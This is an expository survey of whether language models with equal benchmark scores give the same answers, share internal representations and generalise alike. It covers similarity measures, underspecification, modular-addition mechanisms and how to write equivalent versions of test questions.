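# Testing whether language models with similar benchmark scores share internal representations and generalise alike

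## What is being compared: scores, answers, representations and generalisation

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is to follow. Researchers usually compare these models by their accuracy on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. It is easy to compute and makes models easy to rank. But two models that both score 80% may have missed the same questions or different ones, and their scores may differ on other questions. Accuracy also doesn't show whether they reached their answers in the same way. Finding out requires other measurements, some of the models' individual answers and some of the numbers inside the networks.

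### Activations as vectors

A neural network is a chain of functions, each of which is one layer. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write it as f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽¹⁾. A layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and returns a new list. These new numbers are its activations, one for each of its units (or neurons).

A list of D numbers is a vector, that is, a point in a space with D dimensions. The reason for thinking of activations this way is practical: points have distances and angles between them, so one can ask whether a layer places two inputs close together or far apart. Run N inputs through the network, stack the vectors as rows, and the result is a table with N rows and D columns. That table is the layer's representation of those inputs. (Papers on language models sometimes also call the written form of a question its "representation".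 "Format" is the safer word for that.)

Comparing representations is more complicated in language models because they process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each layer holds a vector for every token. A researcher has to choose what to compare, such as the vector at the last token or the average over the whole question.

Comparing two networks neuron by neuron rarely makes sense, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary and the layers being compared may have different numbers of them. Most methods therefore compare how the same inputs lie relative to one another in each network's representations.

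### World models and generalisation

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term "world model" lacks a precise definition. In reinforcement learning, it usually means a predictor. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines it as an internal model of how an environment changes over time and how those changes depend on an agent's actions. The sense that matters for comparing language models is more modest, namely an internal encoding of a task's underlying structure (its states, relations and rules) that the model uses across different questions. For a maze, this might be an encoding of which cells connect, used both to find paths and to judge distances.

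Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn the encoding part of this into something testable. Their example is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The world w is a real living room. A camera turns it into an input α(w), and the early layers, h, turn that input into activations. Let φ(w) be a much simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains a world model if some simple function p recovers the description from the activations, at least approximately:

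p(h(α(w))) = φ(w)

Researchers usually choose a linear p, fit it to data and call it a linear probe. The function has to be simple because a complicated enough p could compute the position from the camera image by itself, and we would learn nothing about the network from its success. For the same reason, a world model counts as "learned" only if no comparably simple function can compute the description directly from the input, and as "emergent" only if none can compute it from the output.

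None of this shows that the network uses the encoding. The paper therefore adds a causal condition, illustrated with a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron in this network tracked the sentiment of the text. When experimenters fixed that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative continuations, and when they fixed it at one, the network wrote positive continuations.

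High accuracy is not part of the definition of a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg see little point in saying that a program has a model of tic-tac-toe if it predicts every next board from a lookup table of move sequences. They also allow for mixed cases, such as a network trained on the board game Othello that encodes the board internally but still relies on brittle rules of thumb for some predictions. They expect to find at most "local" world models in general-purpose systems, which means models that operate on only some inputs.

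A model generalises when its performance on one set of inputs carries over to another. This is hardest under distribution shift, when the inputs a model is given later differ from those it was trained or tested on. The tic-tac-toe table is useless on a four-by-four board, however well it did on the usual one. To generalise alike, two models should succeed and fail on the same new inputs; an equal fall in their scores is not enough.

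### Five senses of likeness

Two models can be alike in at least five senses, and each calls for a different kind of test.

| Sense | What has to match | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | The share of benchmark questions answered correctly | Benchmark accuracy |
| Same answers | The answer to each question, mistakes included | Item-by-item disagreement |
| Same answers under distribution shift | The answers to inputs unlike those in the benchmark | Disagreement on new or rewritten questions |
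| Same representational structure | Which inputs a layer places near each other | Similarity scores computed on activations |
| Same causal use | What happens to the output when that structure changes | Interventions: removing activity, or swapping it between inputs or models |

Identical answers guarantee identical scores, but two models can also reach the same score with different answers. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, the share of questions on which they disagree lies between |e₁ − e₂| and e₁ + e₂ (or 1, if the sum is larger). Two models that both score 80% can therefore disagree on anywhere from none to 40% of the questions. At 95% the maximum is 10%, so a benchmark on which both models score close to 100% can reveal few differences between their answers.

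Klabunde and colleagues also list Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance: κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected from how often each model picks each option. If two models agree on 70% of four-option questions and each uses the options equally often, pₑ is 0.25 and κ is 0.6. This value can overstate how alike the models are, because kappa does not correct for the agreement that arises when both models are right. Two models that each score 80%, with independent errors and wrong answers spread evenly, would agree on about 65% of such questions.

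Models that agree on the benchmark may still disagree on other inputs. Klabunde and colleagues warn that models can agree because the questions are easy, and inputs from outside the usual distribution tend to amplify differences. Rewriting questions in equivalent versions is a convenient way to produce new inputs, since the experimenter already knows the right answers.

Even if two models gave the same answer to every input, they might not share internal representations, just as quicksort and bubblesort return the same sorted list by different procedures. It is safer to infer an internal difference from different answers, because these require a difference in either the representations at some layer or the final step that turns a representation into an answer.

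A network can contain structure that it does not use, which is easy to overlook. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a layer whose activations fall into two blocks. One block contains a world model, but the later layers use only the other block. A probe would find the world model, and a similarity score could match it to the same structure in a second network, even though the world model has no effect on the first network's output.

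Showing that a network uses the information in its activations requires an intervention. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, works with small networks that read a run of symbols and must then produce the same number of response symbols. The experimenter copies the part of the activation vector that seems to carry the count from the network's processing of a five-symbol sequence into its processing of a three-symbol one. If the network now produces five responses, that part carries the count and the network uses it. Grant extends this test to pairs of networks. The method learns a rotation of each network's activation space that gathers the relevant information into a few dimensions, then copies the values in those dimensions from each network to the other and checks whether the receiving network behaves as the copied values imply. All of these networks got more than 99.99% of trials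 right, so accuracy did not distinguish them, but recurrent networks trained on different number tasks could still encode numbers differently.

An older technique, model stitching, feeds one network's activations through a learned map into the later layers of another. Grant considers it weaker evidence of similarity because the map runs in only one direction and only has to produce inputs good enough for the receiving layers.

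*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that, across a wide range of intervention methods, the altered activations often fall outside what the network produces naturally, so the resulting behaviour may come from a state the network never reaches on its own. This is a reason to combine causal tests with similarity analysis, as Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) did in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*. They studied mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with some analyses in Gemma-2-27B-it, and found a group of components that tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern held for a character's false belief and for a photograph that no longer matches the scene.

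A mechanistic interpretation is an account of the algorithm a model carries out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proves necessary and sufficient conditions, in terms of representation similarity, for two models to share one. Its procedure compares many implementations of each model's algorithm, so it involves much more than computing a single similarity score between two layers.

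### Invariance

Let x be a question, f(x) the model's answer, and G a set of permitted changes, meaning changes that leave the correct answer alone: a new wording, other names for the characters, a different layout for the same table. The model is invariant under G if

f(g(x)) = f(x) for every g in G

and for every question x under study. The word "every" makes this a strict condition. One failed rewrite refutes it, while five successful ones only make it more plausible. Invariance is also silent about correctness, since a model that answers "yes" to everything satisfies the equation perfectly.

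Some changes to the input should change the answer in a known way. If a maze is rotated by a quarter turn, the coordinates of the correct path must rotate with it. If "is A closer to B than to C?" becomes "is A closer to C than to B?", the answer should switch between "yes" and "no" unless the two distances are equal. This condition, called equivariance, is f(g(x)) = g*(f(x)), where g* is the matching change to the answer. Which equation applies can depend on what the experimenter records. If the options of a multiple-choice question are shuffled, the content of the chosen option should stay the same but its letter should usually change, so a test that expects the same letter would wrongly score a consistent model as inconsistent.

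One can also require representations to be invariant, but exact equality, h(g(x)) = h(x), is too much to expect at every layer because different wordings consist of different tokens. A looser requirement is that a probe fitted on one version still works on another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a partial failure of invariance on stories in which a character has a false belief. The models' encoding of what the all-knowing reader knows was fairly stable, but their encoding of the character's belief shifted with prompt changes that should not have mattered.

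"Invariant" can also describe a similarity measure. A measure is invariant to rotation if rotating one network's activation vectors leaves the similarity score unchanged. This is a property of the measure, and it implies nothing about whether either network treats two versions of a question alike.

### A common framework, and what it does not contain

*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024; often cited under Sucholutsky's name) offers a shared vocabulary for comparing representations in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. It defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. Studies of it generally have five components: data, systems, measurements, embeddings and an alignment function.

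One of their examples is a 2008 comparison of monkeys and humans. The data were pictures of objects on plain backgrounds, and the systems were the two species. The measurements were electrode recordings from the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, and brain scans of the same region in humans. Because these signals can't be compared directly, the researchers built an embedding for each species, a table of how differently the region responded to each pair of pictures. The alignment function was a rank correlation between the two tables, which showed that the two species' representations had similar structure.

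For two language models, the data would be a set of prompts, and the measurements would be the activations at a chosen layer. The embedding step is optional, and many studies of artificial networks skip it and use the activations directly. The alignment function then reduces the comparison to one number, and the choice of function can determine the result. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine one system that uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, and another with the proportions reversed. Linear regression would rate the two as identical, because each system's activations contain all the information needed to predict the other's. Comparing their similarity tables would rate them as very different.

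Research on representational alignment can be sorted by three aims. Measuring determines how far two systems already agree. Bridging brings their representations into a shared space, for example by learning a linear map from one to the other. Increasing alignment changes at least one of the systems, as when engineers train a small "student" network to reproduce the internal structure of a larger "teacher". Testing whether two equally accurate models work alike mainly involves measuring, although stitching also uses bridging methods.

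In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, a study of language models on mazes written in two text formats, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) mistakenly say that the framework paper argues for evaluating alignment "through invariance tests across equivalent representations" instead of with single-format benchmarks. The framework paper's closest advice is to use stimuli that are as diverse as possible, mix natural and controlled stimuli, and test on held-out categories, because conclusions can depend on the dataset. For example, neurons in the language model BERT appeared to encode song titles on one dataset and the dates of historical events on another.

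The paper recommends matching the presentation format as closely as possible between the two systems, A and B. This controls for format when comparing them, but it does not show whether A would behave the same way in another format. The paper uses "invariance" for a property of an alignment function. For example, a rank correlation does not change when the scale is stretched in a way that preserves order.

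A test of input format would still fit the framework easily, because the formal definition of a system includes how it receives its stimuli. A model reading mazes as lists of connections could count as system A, and the same model reading them as grids of characters could count as system B. The alignment function would then measure how similar the model's representations are in the two formats.

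## Why equal scores do not show that two models work alike

Models with equal scores can, in principle, differ in their answers, generalisation and internal representations. How much this matters for real models has to be measured, and the measurements are better for some of these differences than for others.

### The same score from different answers

Two models that each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly can differ in correctness on anywhere from none to 20 of them. If their errors are independent, both models are right on about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they match in correctness on 82%. (Matching in correctness is easier than giving the same answer, since two models that are both wrong may have picked different wrong options.)

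Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, measured how often language models give different answers to the same questions. They used 12,032 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 disciplines, and 448 from GPQA, a set of expert-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Pairs of models with comparable accuracy disagreed on 16–66% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17–65% of the GPQA questions. Among models that scored above 60%, the ranges were 16–38% for MMLU-Pro and 17–32% for GPQA.

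The largest disagreement among the top models, 38%, is smaller than we would expect if their errors were independent. Two models that each score 70% and err independently would differ in correctness on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of questions, and they would disagree on a few more where both are wrong. The comparison is rough because the models' scores varied, but it suggests that strong models share a good part of their errors, even though models with equal scores still disagree on many questions.

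Yang and Wang interpret the disagreement as a sign of systematic differences in how the models represent information and reason about it, but their data don't establish this. They held the prompts fixed and used deterministic decoding, which rules out random sampling as the cause. But a model might also switch to another option because of a small change in the question's layout, or appear to switch because of the software that grades its answer. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own evaluation software with HELM, the evaluation suite that supplied Yang and Wang's GPQA answers. The results for which responses were correct matched closely on some benchmarks, including GSM8K's maths problems, but differed substantially on others. A useful baseline would therefore be how often the same model's graded answers differ between two set-ups. The MMLU-Pro answers date from 2024,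 so the exact percentages describe models that are now old.

Which questions a model gets wrong can matter more than how many it gets wrong. Yang and Wang simulated a drug-safety study of 10,000 patients, in which an automatic annotator reads medical notes and marks who had an adverse reaction. They set the drug's true effect at 1.0. An annotator that missed reactions mainly among treated patients was 93.6% accurate and led to an estimate of 0.37. One that missed them mainly among untreated patients was 93.8% accurate and led to an estimate of 1.43. A third annotator was 85% accurate but made random errors, and it led to an estimate of 0.62, closer to the true effect than either of the others.

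### Underspecification

Two models that agree on nearly every question of a test may still disagree on other kinds of questions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) traces this to underspecified training pipelines. A pipeline (the model design, data and training procedure) is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data, meaning data from the same source that was not used in training. Which model it returns then depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

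Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which all models learn the same flaw. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink was a real clue in the training data, so any model that did as well as possible had to use it, and all such models would fail together on unmarked skin. When a pipeline is underspecified, the training data allow both good and bad solutions with the same score, so retrained copies of one model fail differently from each other. A drop in performance on new inputs could have either cause, so the sign of underspecification is a spread of results across the copies. D'Amour and colleagues found such spreads in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

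In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) deliberately produced models that score alike but work differently. They trained several networks of the same design on the same data, with a penalty whenever two of them were sensitive to the same small changes in the input. On questions about images, three of these networks gave identical answers to most training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the pictures. Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, accuracy on familiar data can't be used to select the model that will do best on unfamiliar data.

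The best-known experiment on language is older and used BERT, a small model by today's standards. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, a dataset in which the model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The copies all started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. On held-out MNLI questions, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and an average pair gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. Every copy got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

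McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, which checks whether a model relies on sentence structure or only on shared words. For example, "the nurse thanked the pilot" does not imply "the pilot thanked the nurse", although both sentences use the same words. On sentences with the subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, where guessing would give 50%. On sentences with an added prepositional phrase, accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

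Different answers on MNLI can hardly explain this, because there were so few. But some HANS results do not fit the pattern. When the first sentence was in the passive voice and did not imply the second, every copy scored between 0% and 4%, a shared failure more like the one with the ink marks.

Some of the spread between retrained copies always comes from chance, because the test set is finite. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase task. For the smaller model, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of similar questions was 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of that spread reflected real differences between the runs. Test-set noise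 of this size is much too small to produce the standard deviation of 17 points that McCoy and colleagues found on the swapped sentences.

The difference between the copies also shows up in their weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that later researchers found that the copies that coped with the word-overlap sentences lie in different basins of the loss landscape from those that failed on them. Roughly, two networks are in the same basin if the weights of one can be changed gradually into those of the other without passing through networks that do much worse on the training task.

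Recent results on larger language models support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a different paper from Yang and Wang's, examines models after pruning, which removes some of their weights to save computation. Pruned models could often still pick the right answer from a list when they could no longer produce it. On TyDiQA, a question-answering dataset, the rate of these "recognition-only" errors was 28.1% for Qwen3-8B, 38.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 49.6% for Phi-3-mini (the prompts differed, so the rates aren't strictly comparable). In every setting, pruning damaged open answers more than multiple-choice ones, so a multiple-choice score made a pruned model look closer to the original than it was. This is a looser test than retraining a model from another seed, because a pruned model is a damaged copy and the two formats may require partly different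 abilities.

Yang and Wang tested language models on tasks where people would actually swap one model for another. They had eight high-performing models regrade pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme. With human grades, the programme's effect was 0.44. With the models' grades, it ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The largest estimate came from a model whose grades had a correlation of 0.65 with the human grades. The model with the highest correlation, 0.73, gave a rather modest estimate. In a second reanalysis, of Russian state television news, the results from some models matched the original finding that the broadcaster credits officials with good news, while the results from others suggested that it blames them for bad news. Yang and Wang had not matched the models for benchmark accuracy, so some of this variation may arise because some models were better than others.

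### One function, many representations

Even two networks that agree on every input, inside the test or outside it, can differ internally. A linear network with two layers is enough to show this. The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁, which gives the hidden activations h = W₁x. The second multiplies these by W₂, which gives the output W₂W₁x. Now take any square matrix G that has an inverse. Since G⁻¹G changes nothing,

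W₂W₁ = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁).

Suppose a two-layer linear network turns an input x into hidden activations h = W₁x and then into an output W₂h. For any invertible matrix G, a network with layers GW₁ and W₂G⁻¹ returns the same output as the original for every input, but its hidden activations are Gh instead of h.

Suppose W₁ is the identity matrix, so that the hidden activations copy the input. For the inputs (1,0) and (1,1), the cosine of the angle between the hidden vectors, a common measure of similarity, is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Setting G = diag(10,1) multiplies the first hidden activation by ten, and the second layer compensates by dividing its first column of weights by ten. The hidden vectors become (10,0) and (10,1), and their cosine rises to 10/√101 ≈ 0.995. With G = diag(1,10), the cosine would be about 0.10. These two rescaled networks give the same output for every input, even though one represents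 (1,0) and (1,1) as nearly the same and the other represents them as nearly unrelated.

Rotations are harmless because they preserve all lengths and angles. A representational similarity matrix records how similarly the network represents each pair of inputs. One common form is HᵀH, where H is the table of hidden activations with one column per input. Replacing H with GH gives HᵀGᵀGH, which is guaranteed to equal HᵀH only if GᵀG is the identity, meaning that G is a rotation or a reflection.

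Real networks are not linear, but some changes to their weights still preserve the output. Many use the ReLU function, which replaces negative activations with zero. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten does not change the output, so the example with G = diag(10,1) works there too. A matrix that mixes neurons generally does change the output.

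Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every solution with the smallest possible squared error for two-layer linear networks whose hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. If minimal training error is the only requirement, the hidden representations can be almost anything. Braun and colleagues arranged them in the shape of an elephant. If the weights must also be as small as possible, the training data completely determine the similarity matrix of the hidden representations, leaving only rotations and reflections free. Minimising the hidden activations together with the output weights also determines the matrix, but it is generally a different one. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore differ in similarity structure even if each meets one of these stricter requirements.

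One might expect good generalisation to push networks towards the representations that the data determine. In this setting it doesn't. Error on new data depends only on the product W₂W₁, which G leaves alone, and the same goes for error under noisy inputs. Noise in the weights is another matter, because it disturbs W₁ and W₂ separately. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

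where X holds the inputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. In the example above, if W₂ is also the identity, this sum is 3 + 2 = 5 before the change and 201 + 1.01 ≈ 202 after it. Networks that must tolerate noisy weights therefore need small activations and small output weights, and with them comes a similarity matrix that depends on the task.

Braun and colleagues tested how far this holds for a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. They could reshape its activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. They also rewrote networks in ways that preserve the output exactly. These changes did not affect the test error, but several made the networks less robust to noise added to the weights.

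The mathematics describes which networks are possible, but ordinary training may rarely produce the more unusual ones. The MNIST network, which started from small weights, learned a task-specific representation even though nothing was added to its training to encourage one. Independently trained models may well be more alike than their outputs require, and some researchers claim that models converge on shared representations. Any such similarity would be a result of training, and researchers would have to look inside the models to establish it.

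*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a tighter result about the last layer of language models. It considers models in which the probability of an answer y to an input x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the final representation of the input and g(y) is a vector for the answer. Models that predict the next token have this form. If two of them have final representations of the same dimension and give exactly the same probabilities for all inputs and answers, then f(x) = Af′(x) for some invertible matrix A. The result requires the vectors for inputs and for answers to each span the whole space, a diversity condition that Nielsen and colleagues consider easy to satisfy for a model like GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. Exact equality therefore determines the last layer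 only up to an invertible linear change, like the one G made above, which can still alter the cosines.

Separately trained models will hardly ever have identical output probabilities, and nearly identical probabilities guarantee much less about the models' representations than identical ones would. Nielsen and colleagues compared outputs using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They constructed pairs of models with an arbitrarily small KL divergence whose final representations are not linear transformations of each other. In one series, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly equivalent representations, never rose above 0.001. This is possible because confident models put almost all their probability on one answer. How they divide the rest among the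 wrong answers barely affects the KL divergence, but it affects where the representations lie, because a representation also has to be closer to some wrong answers than to others.

A milder version occurred in ordinary training. Two image classifiers had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One placed trucks between cars and ships, the other between cars and horses, and the mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. This pair is limited evidence, because the KL divergence between the classifiers was about 1.1, so their probabilities differed even though their performance was similar. Nielsen and colleagues had also confined the representations to two dimensions, which leaves little room to place each of the ten classes near all the classes it resembles.

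Nielsen and colleagues also bound how much two models' representations can differ, using a stricter distance that compares log-probabilities, so that unlikely answers count. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. Since dissimilarity can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). With 1,000 dimensions, ε must be below 0.0005, and the CIFAR-10 models were too far apart to meet the threshold even with two dimensions. On small artificial tasks, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations, so larger models may be more alike than the bound guarantees. The theory covers only the final representations, and extending it to earlier layers is an open problem.

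If one function can have many representations, different representations also do not prove that two models will behave differently on new inputs. The linear network and its rewritten version give the same output for every input, so they generalise identically, yet a similarity score that compares angles would rate them as different. Whether models with low similarity scores tend to generalise differently in practice has to be tested by experiment.

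### One algorithm or two: the case of modular addition

Researchers have examined the insides of small, accurate networks trained on modular addition and still disagree about whether they work alike. Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers modulo 59. The networks usually learned to place the numbers around circles, with the number a at an angle wa for some fixed step w.

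From there, two designs seemed to proceed differently. One was a standard transformer, whose attention mechanism (the part that combines information from different tokens) can multiply quantities. It appeared to add the two angles, as a clock hand does, and Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. In the other design they held attention constant, so this way of multiplying was not available. That network appeared to take the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. For all pairs with the same sum, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so it is enough to work out which line the midpoint is closest to. The lines divide the disc into slices, hence "Pizza". For one circle, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

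Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is close to zero when a and b lie opposite each other, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the slices meet. A Pizza network should therefore be unreliable on such pairs. Zhong and colleagues tested this by cutting each network down to a single circle. The accuracy of the constant-attention network fell to zero at particular values of a − b, while that of the standard transformer did not depend on a − b. The complete networks combine several circles, which compensate for each other's errors, so overall accuracy does not reveal this difference. The networks also differed in symmetry, meaning whether a small change to a's vector affects the output in the same way as the same change to b's. The Clock algorithm should not be symmetric. On a measure of this symmetry,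 the constant-attention network scored 99% and the standard transformer 33%.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that a whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. For example, only 10 has remainders of 3 and 10. In the networks, they say, the neurons of each circle narrow the sum down to a set of candidates, and the network outputs the candidate with the most support across all the circles. It is enough for the number of circles to grow with the logarithm of the modulus. On this account, Clock and Pizza differ like two programs that run the same search with different data structures.

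Several of the same researchers then disputed the difference at the lower level too. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the values entering the first layer of neurons after attention in trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the Clock and Pizza networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation within the group of neurons they examined for one circle, and the points formed the disc expected of a Pizza network. Across hundreds of trained networks, they also compared which input pairs activate neurons most. The distance between the two attention designs was about 0.02, compared with roughly 0.10 to 0.12 between either of them and a simpler network without attention. They prove that the Clock's representation can't arise at this point in the network if the neurons respond as simple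 waves and treat the two inputs symmetrically, and they report that trained networks nearly always meet these conditions.

This is good evidence that the two networks have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought, although the remaining differences were statistically significant and the argument covers only modular addition. The rest of the disagreement is partly about how detailed a description of an algorithm should be. The networks share an algorithm if the description includes only circles and candidates, but the gap between 99% and 33% still counts as a difference if it also includes how the output responds to each input.

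Sharing an algorithm doesn't make two networks interchangeable either. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 and found the same circle-based computation under every training rule that led to generalisation. The rules differed in how many neurons took part. With ordinary training, the effective number, judged by the strength of the outgoing weights, was about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. When every neuron received an equally strong learning signal, it was about 254. Test accuracy was close but not equal, at 99.8% and 97.6% respectively. The networks that used more neurons were more robust when the experimenters deleted neurons at random. Those that used fewer learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that addition had left almost unused.

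## Writing equivalent versions of a task and checking that they are equivalent

Testing a model on equivalent versions of a question requires only its answers, whereas looking inside the network, as researchers did for modular addition, takes a lot of work and access to its activations. But a rewrite that accidentally changes the question can make a consistent model look inconsistent, so checking that the versions are equivalent is as important as writing them.

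### What has to stay the same

The experimenter first decides what the versions must share. Versions of a maze must share the start, the exit and the connections between cells. Versions of a logic question must share the conditions under which the answer would be yes.

*IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a strict definition in which two versions R₁ and R₂ are isomorphic if a one-to-one function φ converts one into the other, φ(R₁) = R₂. The conversion can be reversed, so no information is lost. But the definition ignores how much effort each version takes, so a maze written in cipher would count as isomorphic to the original.

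*Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives rules that are easier to apply to prose. A rewrite must keep the meaning (including quantities and units), the constraints and the goal. It must accept the same answers in the same format, without giving the answer away. To prevent leaks, the language model that writes the new version never sees the answer. A rewrite may suggest a different way of solving the problem.

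### Kinds of change

| What changes | Original | Equivalent version |
|---|---|---|
| Surface wording | If the shop is open, the light is on. The shop is open. Is the light on? | Whenever the shop is open, the light is on. The shop is open. Is the light on? |
| Logical form (contrapositive) | The same question | If the light is not on, the shop is not open. The shop is open. Is the light on? |
| Logical form (double negation) | The same question | The same premises, then: Is it not the case that the light is not on? |
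| Notation and order | √x ≥ 0 | 0 ≤ √x |
| Data structure | A maze as a list of connected cells | The same maze as a grid of characters |
| Modality | The formula of a function | A plot of the function |

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) concentrates on logical form. Its benchmark has 350 families, each with a base question and four rewrites. Every rewrite applies a named operation, so a failure can be traced to that operation if the name is accurate, but some names are not. For example, one "contrapositive" of a question about whether cats are mammals asks whether someone who denied that they are would be wrong. The original contains no if–then statement, so this is just a rewording with a negation in it.

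Real contrapositives have a related problem, because rewriting a rule as its contrapositive usually adds two negations. *RobustLR* (2022) tested older, fine-tuned models and found that performance fell by about 20% on contrapositives, while the models did better on rewrites that only redistributed "and" and "or". The models were already poor at negation, so it may have caused much of the drop.

*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) rewrote 103 theorems from Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, in up to eight ways. The rewrites changed notation, order and connectives ("if and only if" became "exactly when"), and unpacked definitions ("prime" became "has exactly two positive divisors"). Even a change of notation can introduce an ambiguity. For example, one rewrite about remainders used "modulus", which can also mean an absolute value.

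IsoBench varies the modality of a task by presenting each of its 1,887 problems as an image and in one or more text versions. A function appears as a plot, a formula or code, and a network of nodes appears as a drawing, a table of numbers or a story about driving between cities. The models of 2024 did better with text than with images, by 28.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus.

Newer models' answers still depend on the format. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten models the text, the image or both. The models gave the same answer in all three conditions in 80.9% of cases on problems about whether a function is even or odd, but in only 54.6% on problems about the maximum flow through a network. *Compose and Fuse* (2025) also used IsoBench, and its results show little or no gain from adding the image to the text, as one would hope if the image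 contains nothing new.

Some of IsoBench's versions aren't equivalent by its own definition. One chess notation records every move of a game, while another gives only the current position, which isn't enough to recover the moves. GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered who had won 85.7% of the time when given the moves and 50.4% when given the position. Claude 3 Opus did better with the position, so the extra information doesn't always help. In a chemistry problem, the image shows coloured particles for the model to count, but the text states that there are eight in one solution and four in the other, so a model given the text doesn't have to count them.

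### One maze in two formats

Here is a small maze as a grid of characters, with S for the start, E for the exit, dots for open cells and # for walls:

```
S . .
# . #
. . E
```

The same maze can be written as a list of connections. Coordinates give the column and then the row, counting from (0,0) at the top left, as in the maze study by Li and colleagues:

```
(0,0)-(1,0)   (1,0)-(2,0)   (1,0)-(1,1)
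(1,1)-(1,2)   (0,2)-(1,2)   (1,2)-(2,2)
start (0,0), exit (2,2), size 3 x 3
```

Converting each format into the other checks that the two are equivalent. In the grid, two cells are connected wherever an open cell has an open neighbour to its right or below it, which gives exactly the six pairs in the list. In the other direction, every cell that occurs in the list is open, and the two that never occur, (0,1) and (2,1), are the walls. Both formats also have the same shortest path, which runs through (1,0), (1,1) and (1,2) and takes four steps.

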